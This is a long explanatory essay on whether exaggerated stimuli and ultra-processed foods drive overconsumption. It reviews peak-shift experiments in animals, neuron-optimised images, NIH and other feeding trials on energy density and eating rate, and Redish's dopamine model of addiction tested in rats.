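*Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions*, for example, describes the preferences of shell-dwelling fish as open-ended, but the longest replica shell was about 60.6 mm long, and the longest of the 113 real shells the researchers measured was 60.0 mm.

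In 1971 Ernst, Engberg and Thomas tested directly whether the range of test stimuli matters. They rewarded pigeons for pecking at a light of one intensity and not at another, then showed them a series of intensities without reward. In every bird, the strongest response shifted away from the unrewarded intensity. Six of the birds saw only three intensities beyond the rewarded one. Four of these peaked before the end of that range, while two responded most to the most extreme light. Another six birds saw a wider range, and all of them peaked before the end of it.

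With only twelve birds, the difference between the groups is weak evidence. If two birds' responses would have kept rising over any range, both birds would land in the narrow group 23 per cent of the time by chance. But the other ten birds' responses peaked, four of them even in the narrow test, which is hard to reconcile with an endless rise. Ghirlanda and Enquist acknowledge that intensity gradients sometimes turn down, and point out that real animals bring many other experiences to a test, learned and inherited. That may be right, but allowing for those experiences also makes their prediction harder to refute.

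*Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat* (Kosaki and Pearce, 2015) reports a similar result in rats that learned to look for objects of a certain length. The rats could escape a square pool by finding a platform hidden just under the water. Two opposite walls each had a black panel with a platform beside it, and the other two walls were bare. After training, the researchers removed the platforms and put a panel of the familiar length on one wall and a longer or shorter one opposite. They then measured how long each rat searched in each place.

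Rats trained with a 50 cm panel spent more time near a 100 cm panel than near the 50 cm one, and rats trained with a 25 cm panel preferred a 50 cm one. But rats trained with a 25 cm panel showed almost no preference for a 100 cm panel, which was four times as long. They spent 29 per cent of their time near the 100 cm panel and 25 per cent near the 25 cm one, a difference that could easily be chance. Rats trained with the longer panel of a pair never preferred the shorter one.

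Kosaki and Pearce suggest that Spence's theory may explain this. The bare walls, which never had a platform, would act as an unrewarded stimulus of zero length. Doubling the panel's length moves it further from zero and strengthens the response, while quadrupling it goes past the length at which the response peaks. They are cautious because they have no separate evidence that the rats learned to avoid bare walls. The two rival explanations they considered fit the results less well. If longer panels simply had more effect, rats trained with them should have searched beside them more during training, and they didn't. If a long panel were just a short panel with more added, adding to it should not have strengthened the response.

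Earlier experiments had found that responses rose steadily with intensity. Rabbits trained to blink at a quiet tone blinked more as it got louder, and 67 experiments done in Ivan Pavlov's laboratory between 1924 and 1941 also showed stronger responses to more intense lights, whistles and bells. Kosaki and Pearce suspect that these researchers might have found a downturn too if they had used more intense stimuli, though they allow that length and loudness may work differently. So there is good evidence that a response can rise some way past the tuning range, but not that it can keep rising indefinitely.

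### Pictures made for a single neuron

Behavioural experiments can compare only a handful of stimuli. Neuroscientists have run much larger searches by recording from neurons in a monkey's brain and using the neurons' activity to choose pictures. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) did this in the inferotemporal cortex, which is involved in recognising objects.

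The researchers used a neural network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. They began with 40 random grey textures, showing each for a tenth of a second and counting how often the neuron fired. They kept the ten lists behind the most effective pictures and made thirty new ones by mixing and randomly altering successful lists. They repeated this for up to 250 rounds, over one to three hours. In between, they showed ordinary images of faces, bodies and places to check whether the neuron's responses were drifting.

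They ran 46 such searches in six monkeys. In nearly all the searches, the response to the synthetic pictures rose, by an average of 25 to 84 spikes a second depending on the monkey, while the response to the ordinary images stayed about level. That increase is relative to the random textures at the start, so it doesn't show how far the response went beyond the response to natural images. The strongest responses to the two kinds of picture differed significantly in 25 of the 46 searches, and the synthetic picture produced the stronger response in 24 of those.

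Searching through thousands of synthetic pictures makes it more likely that an unusually high response is recorded by luck, so a retest is better evidence. The researchers retested one neuron two days later with 2,550 natural images and the best synthetic picture from each round, showing each picture ten to twelve times. The pictures from the later rounds still drew the larger responses. At another site, a natural image drew the largest response, by four spikes a second, or 3.7 per cent of the site's maximum. The image showed a staff member who visited the monkeys every day in a protective mask and gown.

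Many of the winning pictures did not show recognisable objects, though some had features of faces or bodies. Natural images that closely resembled a neuron's winning picture drew stronger responses than less similar ones, but weaker responses than the picture itself. Ponce and colleagues suggest that these neurons respond along scales that extend beyond anything a monkey normally sees, though they don't claim to have found the end of any scale. Units in an artificial network behaved similarly. Most of the evolved pictures drew stronger responses than any of more than 1.4 million photographs, including those used to train the network.

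In another 2019 study, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo built a computer model of how neurons in area V4, an earlier stage of visual processing, respond to images. They then used it to design pictures that should make a chosen site fire more than it normally does. On average, these pictures made the neurons about 40 per cent more active than natural images did. According to Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*, the model's predictions were nearly 90 per cent accurate for natural images but only about 54 per cent for synthetic ones. So the model could find pictures that drove the neurons harder, even though it was much less reliable at predicting the responses to them.

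The comparison with natural images was also limited. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* (2024) appears to analyse the same recordings and describes its natural images as 640 grey pictures of computer-drawn objects on random backgrounds. A monkey sees far more than that in a day. Any search is also limited by the pictures its generator can make, so for *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026), researchers ran two searches side by side on the same neuron, each with a different image generator.

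There is some evidence of the same effect in people. Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023), in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, used brain scans to compare responses to the natural and synthetic images that a model had picked as most effective. An area that responds to faces and another that responds to bodies were more active for the synthetic images.

These results don't show that a monkey or a person would choose such pictures. Ponce's monkeys only had to keep their eyes on one spot while the images flashed past, and the recorded neurons help identify what is in view, not how rewarding it is. A researcher could test whether a synthetic picture is also more rewarding by letting the monkeys press a lever to see it and counting the presses before they lost interest.

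## Why do people overeat on ultra-processed diets?

Feeding trials measure how much someone eats before stopping, which most of the animal experiments could not do. Researchers serve more food than anyone is likely to finish, ask people to eat as much or as little as they want, and weigh the leftovers. In the best-known trial, people ate about 500 kilocalories more a day when most of their food was ultra-processed (roughly, made in factories from industrial ingredients), though they did not find it clearly more pleasant. Much of the difference was probably because the food had more calories per gram and was quicker to eat, so people had taken in more energy by the time they felt like stopping.

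### How a meal ends

Satiation is the process by which consuming something reduces the drive to consume more of it. During a meal, it depends on several signals. As the stomach fills, its wall stretches and eating more becomes uncomfortable. This signal depends mainly on volume, so a bowl of thin soup stretches the stomach about as much as a bowl of custard. The intestine also detects fat, carbohydrate and protein, and responds partly by releasing hormones such as PYY, which suppresses appetite. These responses come later because food has to reach the intestine first.

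How long food stays in the mouth also affects how much people eat. Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) explain in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* that texture affects the size of each bite and how often people chew it. Food that needs more chewing gives them longer to taste each mouthful, and they tend to eat less of it.

People also learn how filling a food is. Someone who once felt ill after three slices of cheesecake may decide before eating to take only one next time. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis* (Flynn, Hall and colleagues, 2022) points out that this works only if a food's taste remains a reliable guide to its calories. If a manufacturer changes the recipe but keeps the taste, the eater's experience of the old version no longer helps.

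Finally, people get bored with a flavour as they eat it, while other flavours stay appealing. Psychologists call this sensory-specific satiety. It explains why someone who can't face more stew may still want pudding.

People can eat too many calories before the volume signal stops them if their food has a high energy density, meaning many calories per gram. Cucumber has about 0.15 kcal per gram and pecans have 7.26. Someone who stops after 1,000 g of food in a day eats 1,000 kcal if the food has 1 kcal per gram, and 2,000 kcal if it has 2. The stomach fills to the same point in both cases, so the limit works as usual, but the person eats twice as much energy in the second.

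### What counts as ultra-processed

Most trials use the NOVA classification, which sorts foods into four groups by how much they were processed and why. The ultra-processed group contains foods whose ingredients come mainly from industrial food manufacturing, according to NIH's *IRP study finds heavily processed foods cause overeating and weight gain*. Typical examples are sugary drinks, packaged bread, breakfast cereals, chicken nuggets and instant soup. Critics find the system too imprecise to base dietary advice on. The US government has not settled on its own definition, and in October 2026 more than 100 experts urged it to release one, as reported in PBS News' *Why experts are pushing RFK Jr. to release a federal definition of ultraprocessed foods* (2026).

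Hyper-palatable food is a separate category from ultra-processed food. Kevin Hall, who led the main trials at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), told Bonnie Liebman of *Nutrition Action* that it means food high in fat and sugar, fat and salt, or carbohydrate and salt. The definition depends on what a food contains, not on whether people enjoy it. Home-made potatoes with plenty of butter and salt could qualify, even though they are not ultra-processed.

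### Twenty people on a hospital ward

Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, had ten men and ten women live on a hospital ward for four weeks. Each person spent two weeks on a diet that got about 80 per cent of its calories from ultra-processed food and two weeks on a diet that contained none, in random order. The researchers served about twice as much food as each person needed, and allowed up to an hour for each meal. They matched the two diets fairly closely for calories, fat, carbohydrate and fibre, and the meals for sugar and salt as well.

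People ate 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one. They gained 0.9 kg in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg on the other. The extra calories came from carbohydrate and fat, while protein intake stayed almost the same. One possible reason is that people keep eating until they have had enough protein, and the ultra-processed diet had slightly less of it per calorie. Hall and colleagues calculated that this could explain at most half of the difference. The protein explanation also doesn't show why people didn't eat more of the high-protein foods on their trays.

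The ratings give little sign that people ate more because they liked the food more. Pleasantness scores for the two diets differed by about 5 points out of 100, which could be due to chance, and hunger and fullness scores were also similar. But people rated pleasantness after their first bite, which may not predict how much they wanted later bites. The researchers also adjusted the hunger and fullness scores for calories eaten, so the scores don't directly show how full people felt when they stopped.

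Fasting blood levels of the hormone PYY were higher after the unprocessed diet than after the ultra-processed one, which fits with people eating less on the unprocessed diet. But the researchers took the blood before breakfast at the end of each diet, when people had already lost or gained weight, so the results can't show which signal ended a particular meal.

The trial's biggest weakness is that the diets differed in energy density. The ultra-processed meals were low in fibre, so the researchers dissolved fibre supplements in the drinks. Counting the drinks, both sets of meals had about 1 kcal per gram. Without them, the ultra-processed food had 1.96 kcal per gram and the unprocessed food 1.06. Drinks do little to make people feel full, so the diets were much less alike than the matched figures suggest. People also ate the ultra-processed meals faster. And as *Interpreting ultraprocessed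 food trial evidence* notes, the dishes differed, with ravioli on one menu and baked cod on the other. The trial shows that one set of menus led people to eat more than another, but not how much of that was due to processing.

The difference in intake between the diets nearly disappeared on the one day a week that participants spent in a sealed chamber that measured their energy use. On those days they ate from a separate menu and consumed 2,651 kcal on the ultra-processed diet and 2,627 kcal on the other. Either the chamber changed how they ate or the effect depends on which dishes are on the menu.

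Intake on the ultra-processed diet also fell by about 25 kcal each day, but the gap between the diets was still 459 kcal in the second week. People may have been slowly learning how filling the food was, though two weeks is too short to tell whether the decline would have continued.

### Separating density from processing

Hall then began a larger trial at the NIH to find out which property of the food led people to overeat. Each participant ate four diets, in varying order, for one week per diet. The researchers matched all four for protein, fat, carbohydrate, sugar, salt and fibre. Hall's slides, *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods*, describe the meals.

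| Diet | Calories from ultra-processed food | Energy density without drinks (kcal per gram) | Calories from hyper-palatable food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 0% | 0.99 | 53% |
| Ultra-processed, low in both | 81% | 1.01 | 55% |
| Ultra-processed, high in density only | 80% | 1.90 | 56% |
| Ultra-processed, high in both | 88% | 1.95 | 74% |

The slides give interim results for 18 people. They ate about 1,000 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet that was high in both properties than on the minimally processed diet. Hall told Liebman that they gained about two pounds in that week. They did not overeat on the ultra-processed diet that was low in both properties. That diet still contained plenty of dyes, preservatives and emulsifiers, so Hall doubts that additives do much to make people eat more.

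Hall also lists gaps of about 630, 200 and 170 kcal. These add up to 1,000, so they are probably the differences between successive diets in the table. If so, raising the energy density increased intake by about 630 kcal. Adding hyper-palatable food and switching from minimally processed to ultra-processed food at low density each increased it by about 200 kcal or less. Either of these smaller differences could be due to chance. People rated all four diets about equally pleasant, and their appetite ratings and eating speed didn't differ significantly.

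Even in the diets labelled low in hyper-palatable food, more than half the calories came from it. The trial therefore compares diets high in such food with diets even higher in it, and can't show what would happen if people ate none. The trial enrolled 66 people and has since finished, but its final results do not appear to be out yet.

Processing may still affect the body in other ways. Dolan (2026), in *Even when calories and nutrients match, ultraprocessed foods trigger a larger insulin surge*, reports a trial in which an ultra-processed meal raised insulin more than a whole-food meal with nearly identical nutrients. This difference in how the body handles a meal doesn't necessarily make people eat more.

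### Trials with other designs

If energy density matters most, a carefully chosen ultra-processed diet should do less harm, and one trial suggests that it does. *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight and cardiometabolic health* reports on 55 adults in England who were given two diets for eight weeks each. Both diets followed the government's healthy-eating guide, and people could eat as much as they liked. They lost 2.06 per cent of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05 per cent on the ultra-processed one.

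Participants in the trial ate freely and lost weight on both diets. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre took this as evidence against the idea that ultra-processed food causes overeating because it is hyper-palatable. But all the participants were overweight and already got at least half their calories from ultra-processed food, so the trial's ultra-processed diet may have been better than their usual one. They also lost about twice as much weight on the minimally processed diet, which Hall says was less energy-dense.

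Other trials are harder to interpret. In a Japanese study, nine men with overweight or obesity ate 813.5 kcal more a day on an ultra-processed diet. They spent only a week on each diet and knew which one they were eating, and the diets differed in fibre. *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake and Body Weight* describes a three-week trial by Preston and colleagues in which 43 men took in about the same energy on both diets. But the researchers had assigned the men to adequate or excess calories, so appetite probably had little effect on how much they ate. The men also ate at home, with no objective check on whether they kept to the diet.

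*The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025) tests whether ultra-processed food changes how much people eat afterwards. Twenty-seven people aged 18 to 25 spent two weeks on a diet that was 81 per cent ultra-processed and two weeks on one with no ultra-processed food. Each diet had just enough calories to keep their weight steady. After each diet, they ate freely from a buffet containing both kinds of food, and overall they ate about the same amount either way. Those aged 18 to 21 ate more after the ultra-processed diet, but this result came from an exploratory split of an already small group. If the overall result holds, two weeks of ultra-processed food doesn't do much to weaken the limit on how much people eat, and they overeat mainly while the food is in front of them.

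### Do people eat less of denser food?

If volume were the only limit on eating, people would eat the same weight of food whatever its energy density, and their calorie intake would rise in proportion to that density. Researchers call this passive overconsumption because the eater doesn't intend to take in more calories. Many short experiments in which researchers secretly changed a recipe have found roughly this pattern.

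Flynn and colleagues doubted that it applies to ordinary food. They reanalysed 1,519 meals from the ward trial, leaving out drinks and any meal that someone had almost entirely finished. Calories rose with energy density up to 1.41 kcal per gram. Above that they fell slightly, so people were cutting their portions by more than enough to offset the extra density. Food diaries from 1,724 British adults showed a similar pattern, with calories starting to fall at 1.75 kcal per gram.

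Flynn and colleagues explain this with two signals, the volume of the food and its calories. Someone who wants 875 kcal needs 875 g of food at 1 kcal per gram, so the stomach may well fill up first. At 2.5 kcal per gram, 350 g is enough, which leaves room for more. The calories then end the meal, partly because the gut detects them and partly because the eater has learned what to expect. The researchers add that some people may also deliberately eat less of a calorie-dense food because they worry about their weight.

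Both data sets record what people happened to eat, so denser meals may have differed from lighter ones in other ways, such as being served in smaller portions. Finlay, Boyland and colleagues therefore ran two experiments for *Passive overconsumption* (2024). In one, 34 people had half a sandwich and then as much as they wanted of one of three vanilla desserts, a different one each week. In the other, 32 people had chilli and chips made to three energy densities.

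| Food | Energy density (kcal per gram) | Amount eaten (g) | Energy eaten (kcal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yogurt | 1.2 | 158 | 186 |
| Ice cream | 1.9 | 100 | 186 |
| Cheesecake | 3.5 | 123 | 427 |
| Light chilli and chips | 1.1 | 481 | 530 |
| Medium chilli and chips | 1.7 | 482 | 848 |
| Rich chilli and chips | 3.1 | 431 | 1,314 |

With the chilli, people hardly adjusted at all. They ate slightly less of the rich version than the light one, but took in about two and a half times as many calories. They didn't make up for it later either, eating 1,425 kcal from a snack box and an evening meal after the light lunch and 1,454 kcal after the rich one.

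Among the desserts, people ate much less ice cream than yogurt and got the same number of calories from each. But they ate more cheesecake than ice cream, although cheesecake was nearly twice as energy-dense. The two-signal explanation predicts the opposite, that people adjust how much they eat well at high densities and little at low ones.

The chilli is an imperfect test of learned expectations because the three versions looked and tasted much alike. The desserts are a better test, since people knew them and could tell them apart. But participants ate yogurt about ten times a month and cheesecake less than once, so they had less chance to learn how filling cheesecake is. When Finlay and colleagues allowed for familiarity, most of the results stayed the same, including the large difference in calories.

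*Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* (Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the ward trial by the weight of solid food eaten. People ate an average of 666 g per meal on the unprocessed diet and 424 g on the ultra-processed one, and all twenty ate more by weight on the unprocessed diet. If volume alone had determined when they stopped eating, the two weights should have been about equal.

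An average unprocessed meal weighed 666 g and contained 719 kcal. The same weight of ultra-processed food would have contained about 1,300 kcal, but people ate 830 kcal at an average ultra-processed meal. By eating less food, they avoided about four-fifths of the calories that the extra density would have added. The same calculation for the rich chilli gives only about one-sixth. People on the ward could see that the meals were different, and the menu repeated after a week, whereas the chilli was disguised. This fits the idea that people adjust better when they can recognise a rich food, though the experiments differed in many other ways.

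Even a fairly good adjustment can leave a lot of extra energy. The remaining fifth was about 110 kcal a meal, or 330 kcal a day, from solid food. The full difference at meals was about 500 kcal a day, so drinks seem to have supplied roughly a third of it.

### Was it the choice of food?

Brunstrom and colleagues think the amount people ate depended largely on which foods they picked from the tray. On the unprocessed diet, they finished nearly all the blueberries and ate large helpings of spinach and green beans, but left much of the pasta, steak and potatoes. Food with less than 1 kcal per gram, mostly fruit and vegetables, made up 52 per cent of what they ate by weight. The researchers suggest that people were seeking vitamins and minerals, which on an unprocessed diet come largely from bulky, low-calorie food that fills the stomach. On the ultra-processed diet, foods such as pancakes and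 fortified cereal supplied both vitamins and plenty of calories, so people didn't have to choose between the two.

The trial supports this idea less than it first seems to. Brunstrom and colleagues argue that the low energy density of the unprocessed meals resulted from people's choices. But the food served averaged 1.06 kcal per gram, and the food people ate averaged 1.08. For the ultra-processed meals, both figures were 1.96. People did choose some foods over others, but eating the same fraction of everything would have given nearly the same energy density, so the menus set the density and people mostly decided how much to eat.

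The trial also didn't test whether people want vitamins. The side salad was low in calories too, and participants ate only a quarter of it. Researchers could test this by adding vitamins to the richer unprocessed foods and seeing whether people ate fewer vegetables.

### Eating faster than the signals arrive

Soft food needs little chewing, so people can swallow a lot of it before the gut responds. On the ward, participants ate ultra-processed meals at 48 kcal a minute and unprocessed meals at 31 kcal a minute. But higher energy density raises that rate even if nobody chews faster, so the comparison doesn't isolate eating speed.

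Forde and colleagues isolated the effect of eating speed better in a Dutch trial called Restructure. They gave 41 people two diets for two weeks each, with a two-week break in between. Both diets got about 95 per cent of their calories from ultra-processed food and had an energy density of about 1.5 kcal per gram. All the foods were ordinary supermarket products, but one diet had textures that people eat slowly and the other had textures they eat quickly. Nobody told the participants to change their pace, and only four guessed that the study was about texture or eating speed.

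People ate 369 kcal a day less on the slow diet, and 37 of the 41 ate at least 80 kcal less. The difference didn't shrink over the two weeks. People liked the two diets equally, at about 70 out of 100, and any differences in appetite before and after meals were tiny, so they were about as satisfied with 2,301 kcal a day as with 2,671.

Over two weeks, 369 kcal a day adds up to about 5,200 kcal, roughly the energy in half a kilo of body fat. People lost 0.43 kg of fat on the slow diet, about as expected, although their total weight didn't change significantly on either diet. The main doubt is that the diets differed in fat, which supplied 33 per cent of the calories served on the fast diet and 22 per cent on the slow one. Forde and colleagues still found a gap of about 310 kcal a day after adjusting for this.

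Eating speed and energy density can also act together. *The Effect of Energy Density and Eating Rate on Ad Libitum Energy Intake* (2025) reports an experiment in which 69 people came to five lunches and ate as many sandwiches as they wanted. They took in 570 kcal from a slow-to-eat sandwich with 1.9 kcal per gram, about 960 kcal from a standard sandwich, and 1,143 kcal from a quick-to-eat sandwich with 3.8 kcal per gram.

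Dividing calories by density shows that people ate about 300 g of both the slow, light sandwich and the fast, rich one. If faster eating normally leads people to eat more, the extra density must have led them to eat less, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Density could have had the larger effect in the ward trial, where people ate the much less dense food more slowly but ate more of it by weight. This weakens Brunstrom and colleagues' argument that this pattern rules out speed as an explanation.

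In the four-diet trial, calorie intake rose without any significant difference in eating speed, so faster eating isn't always necessary for overeating. Soft food removes small delays during which someone might have stopped eating, much as autoplay does in a video app.

### Fat with carbohydrate, and variety

Density and speed help people eat more calories before fullness signals end the meal. Mixing fat with carbohydrate may also make food more rewarding. Earlier experiments cited by Brunstrom and colleagues found that people value a food with a fairly even mix of the two, such as a croissant, more than one with the same calories mostly from fat, such as cheese, or mostly from carbohydrate, such as pretzels. The brain seems to respond to fat and carbohydrate through separate pathways, and the two together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

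Brunstrom and colleagues measured how even the mix was. If *x* is the share of a food's fat and carbohydrate calories that comes from carbohydrate, the score is

1 − |2*x* − 1|

A food scores 1 if fat and carbohydrate supply equal calories, and 0 if it contains only one of them. A food with 90 per cent of those calories from carbohydrate scores 0.2. On the ward, the foods people ate at lunch averaged 0.65 on the ultra-processed diet and 0.43 on the unprocessed one. People also combined foods to make the mix more even, and their more even meals contained more calories. Written descriptions of meals that combine fat and carbohydrate go back at least to the fourteenth century, but manufacturers have made it easier by selling foods that are already mixed.

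Brunstrom and colleagues predicted 289 of the 330 extra kcal a day from solid food using the evenness of the mix and the share of calories from low-density food. Part of this result follows from how they measured the second factor. Someone who takes another helping of lasagne eats more calories and also lowers the share that comes from vegetables, so total calories would rise as that share fell, whatever the reason for the extra helping.

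The experimental evidence for a separate effect of hyper-palatable food is modest. In the four-diet trial, increasing its share of the diet probably added no more than about 200 kcal a day. It may also explain part of the Restructure result, because the two diets unintentionally differed in their mix of fat and carbohydrate. Based on what people ate, the mix scored about 0.81 on the fast diet and about 0.62 on the slow diet. Adjusting for fat still left most of the difference in calories, so the mix is unlikely to explain the whole result.

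Variety could increase eating by giving people a new flavour whenever they tire of the last one. None of these trials tested that directly, and Forde and colleagues kept variety the same in both diets. In the original ward trial, ultra-processed lunches averaged 3.64 separate solid foods and unprocessed lunches averaged 4.14. People on the ultra-processed diet overate most at lunch, so the number of different foods can't explain that gap. However, a single packaged food can contain several flavours, which a count of separate foods misses.

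### Attraction or appetite control?

The feeding trials mostly support the view that people overeat ultra-processed food because of how the body controls appetite, rather than because the food attracts them more, as a supernormal stimulus would. People ate hundreds of extra calories from food they rated about as highly as the alternative. Restructure deliberately matched liking, and changing the texture was still enough to change how much people ate.

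However, the trials that recorded the large increases didn't let people choose between the diets, so they provide little evidence about preference. Flynn and colleagues describe other studies in which participants chose between foods. People preferred more energy-dense foods up to about 1.75 kcal per gram, but beyond that the preference weakened and eventually disappeared. So energy density attracts people, but the attraction seems to level off at densities that many ordinary foods reach.

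Whether ultra-processed food counts as supernormal also depends on how one measures the response. On the ward, people ate more calories of it but fewer grams, so it drew the stronger response by calories and the weaker one by weight. Calories are what matter for body weight, but grams may matter just as much when a person decides to stop eating.

High energy density isn't new either. Pecans are more than three times as dense as the solid food in Hall's ultra-processed diets, and people ate nuts long before factories existed. But whole nuts take some chewing, and pecans in their shells take work to open. Food that is dense, soft and always within reach was probably much rarer, so people had less need for a signal to stop them from overeating it.

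## Can a strong reward shift the limit itself?

A strong reward can get past a limit without changing it, or exposure to the reward can move the limit. If energy-dense food only gets past the limit, people stop overeating when they return to ordinary food, but if it moves the limit, they keep eating more. The feeding trials mostly suggest that the limit doesn't move, since people on the ward ate slightly less of the ultra-processed diet as the days passed. But those trials lasted only weeks, and most of the evidence for moving limits comes from research on addictive drugs.

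*Persistent Anhedonia After Intermittent Long-Access Nicotine Self-Administration in Rats* describes a shift that took more than a month to appear. Rats could give themselves nicotine for 23 hours at a time, three times a week. The researchers measured each rat's reward threshold, roughly the weakest electrical stimulation of the brain that it finds rewarding. Stopping nicotine did not change the threshold in the first four weeks but raised it in weeks five and seven, so the rats needed stronger stimulation to find it rewarding. The higher threshold doesn't show that they would also take more nicotine before stopping, which would be a shift in the limit on intake.

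### How prediction stops learning

The best-known theory of how drugs distort reward starts from the fact that learning normally ends once the animal can predict the reward. A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it predicted. According to *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates*, short bursts of firing by dopamine neurons, which are cells deep in the brain, reflect this difference. An unexpected drop of juice produces a burst. If a light always comes before the juice, the neurons gradually start firing in bursts at the light and stop doing so at the juice.

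Suppose each drop of juice is worth 1 and the animal corrects a fifth of its error after each one. It starts by predicting 0, so the first error is 1 and the prediction rises to 0.2. The next error is 0.8, which takes the prediction to 0.36. After twenty drops the error is about 0.01 and learning has nearly stopped.

The animal still drinks the juice, because a predicted reward is still worth having. So prediction error limits how much value the animal learns to attach to juice, not how much juice it drinks.

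### A signal that prediction cannot cancel

In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), Redish proposed that addictive drugs remove this limit on learned value. Many of these drugs raise dopamine chemically, whether or not the animal expected the dose. If the brain treats dopamine as a prediction error, each dose will seem better than predicted.

In the ordinary version of the model, an animal moves from one situation to the next and receives a reward *R*. The prediction error δ and the update to the learned value *V* are

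δ = γ^*d* × (*R* + *V*(next)) − *V*(now)

*V*(now) ← *V*(now) + η × δ

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes a reward worth less the longer the delay *d*, and η is the learning rate. For a drug, Redish added a dopamine surge *D* and changed the first line to

δ = max(γ^*d* × (*R* + *V*(next)) − *V*(now) + *D*, *D*)

The error can now never fall below *D*, however high the prediction goes. Redish's simulations used *R* = 1 and *D* = 0.025. With a learning rate of 0.2, no delay and nothing of value afterwards, the model works like this:

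1. The first dose produces an error of 1.025, and the learned value rises from 0 to 0.205.
2. By the seventeenth dose the value has just passed 1. The value of an ordinary reward of the same size would level off at 1.
3. The error stays at 0.025, so every further dose adds 0.005.
4. After about 217 doses the value reaches 2, although the drug is no better than it was at the start.

A simulated animal therefore chose the drug more often as it gained experience, though it could still choose a large enough alternative reward. Raising the cost reduced drug-taking only about half as steeply as it reduced the pursuit of natural rewards.

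Redish thought it highly unlikely that value really rises without bound, because the body adapts to a drug. He tried a version of his model in which dopamine loses 1 per cent of its effect with each dose, leaving about 37 per cent after a hundred. Values then stayed finite and the behaviour was similar. The loss applied to every reward, so ordinary rewards became less effective too.

### Testing the model in rats

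Blocking experiments can test the model. If a tone already predicts food and an experimenter adds a light to the tone, an animal learns little about the light because it already expects the food. If the reward is instead a drug that always produces a positive prediction error, the animal should learn about the light anyway.

In 2007 Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tried this with cocaine and found that blocking still occurred. *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders* (Jaffe, Pham and colleagues, 2014) argues that cocaine was a poor choice. Cocaine slows the removal of dopamine from between cells and tends to reduce the firing of dopamine neurons, whereas nicotine increases their burst firing.

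The researchers gave 134 rats either food or nicotine. For some rats, the reward came with one cue for ten days, then with that cue and a second one together for four days. For the others, the first cue never signalled the reward, so it couldn't block learning about the second. Each rat could then press one lever that turned on the second cue and another that did nothing, and the researchers compared its presses on the two.

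| Reward | Presses on the cue's lever, first cue predicted reward | Presses on the cue's lever, first cue did not |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 59% | 69% |
| Nicotine | 57% | 55% |

Blocking occurred with food but not with nicotine, as Redish predicted. But 55 per cent is barely above chance, so the nicotine rats had learned little about the second cue even when nothing blocked it. The difference between the food and nicotine results could also be due to chance. The seven rats that responded most to the first nicotine cue pressed 74 per cent of the time for the second, but that analysis didn't compare them with unblocked rats.

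Finding blocking doesn't completely rule out Redish's model either. With the numbers used above, a new cue would gain only 0.005 per pairing. After sixty pairings, the number Jaffe and colleagues used, its value would be 0.3, and a small experiment could miss a weaker effect.

Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*, tested the model more directly by recording from dopamine neurons. Seven rats learned that one tone meant sugar water, another meant an injection of the short-acting opioid remifentanil, and a third meant nothing. Four others never received the drug. If the drug's value keeps growing without limit, the drug tone should produce the larger burst of firing. In the 21 neurons compared, the drug and sugar tones produced bursts of about the same size, although a separate test showed that rats would work harder for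 the drug.

Instead, exposure to the opioid seemed to increase responses to everything. Dopamine neurons fired more in exposed rats than in unexposed rats in response to the sugar tone, the neutral tone and the sugar itself. In a second experiment with eleven other rats, exposed animals again showed larger responses to cues for both plain and drugged water. This suggests that the drug had made the whole reward system more responsive, rather than attaching ever more value to its own cues.

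The result counts against runaway value, but remifentanil may not be an ideal test. Its effect on dopamine neurons built up over tens of seconds, while Redish's model assumes a brief surge on receipt. The researchers also recorded the neurons' firing rather than dopamine release elsewhere in the brain. They didn't swap the cues between rats, so the sounds themselves could have affected the comparison.

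Some evidence still favours part of the model. Redish cites an experiment in which rats' dopamine rose at both a cocaine cue and the drug itself after training, as he predicted. *Disordered gambling* calls the evidence in humans more mixed, and objects that the model makes addiction depend on drugs even though people also become addicted to gambling. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* offers one answer, using a simulated learner that forms a simplified picture of the steps leading to a reward early on and never revises it. Because the picture never quite fits, the same reward keeps producing positive errors without any drug.

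### Pressing a lever for brain stimulation

Electrical stimulation can reward an animal without giving it anything to consume. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats press a lever for a brief current. Rats pressed hundreds of times an hour when the electrode was in certain parts of the brain.

Whether the rats stopped pressing depended on where the electrode was. In longer tests that Olds reported in 1958, rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed until they were exhausted, while those with electrodes in some forebrain areas slowed down much sooner. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats a short daily session in which they could press for food or stimulation. Some rats with hypothalamic electrodes chose stimulation so often that they starved.

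These rats don't show that stimulation moved a limit. The current puts nothing in the stomach, so the usual signal to stop never arrives, and the rats pressed quickly without weeks of exposure. Still, in 1962 Bartley Hoebel and Philip Teitelbaum found that a large meal reduced pressing for stimulation at some hypothalamic sites, which suggests that fullness can weaken even a reward that doesn't involve eating.

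Rats also won't work without limit for just any stimulation. In *At What Stage of Neural Processing Does Cocaine Act*, they rarely did the required work when the current was weak. Lehmann and colleagues cite a study in which rats worked for direct activation of their dopamine neurons. The rats' pressing settled at a steady rate below the maximum, even though each activation still released dopamine. So a signal that prediction can't cancel doesn't have to make behaviour rise endlessly.

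### A milkshake in the scanner

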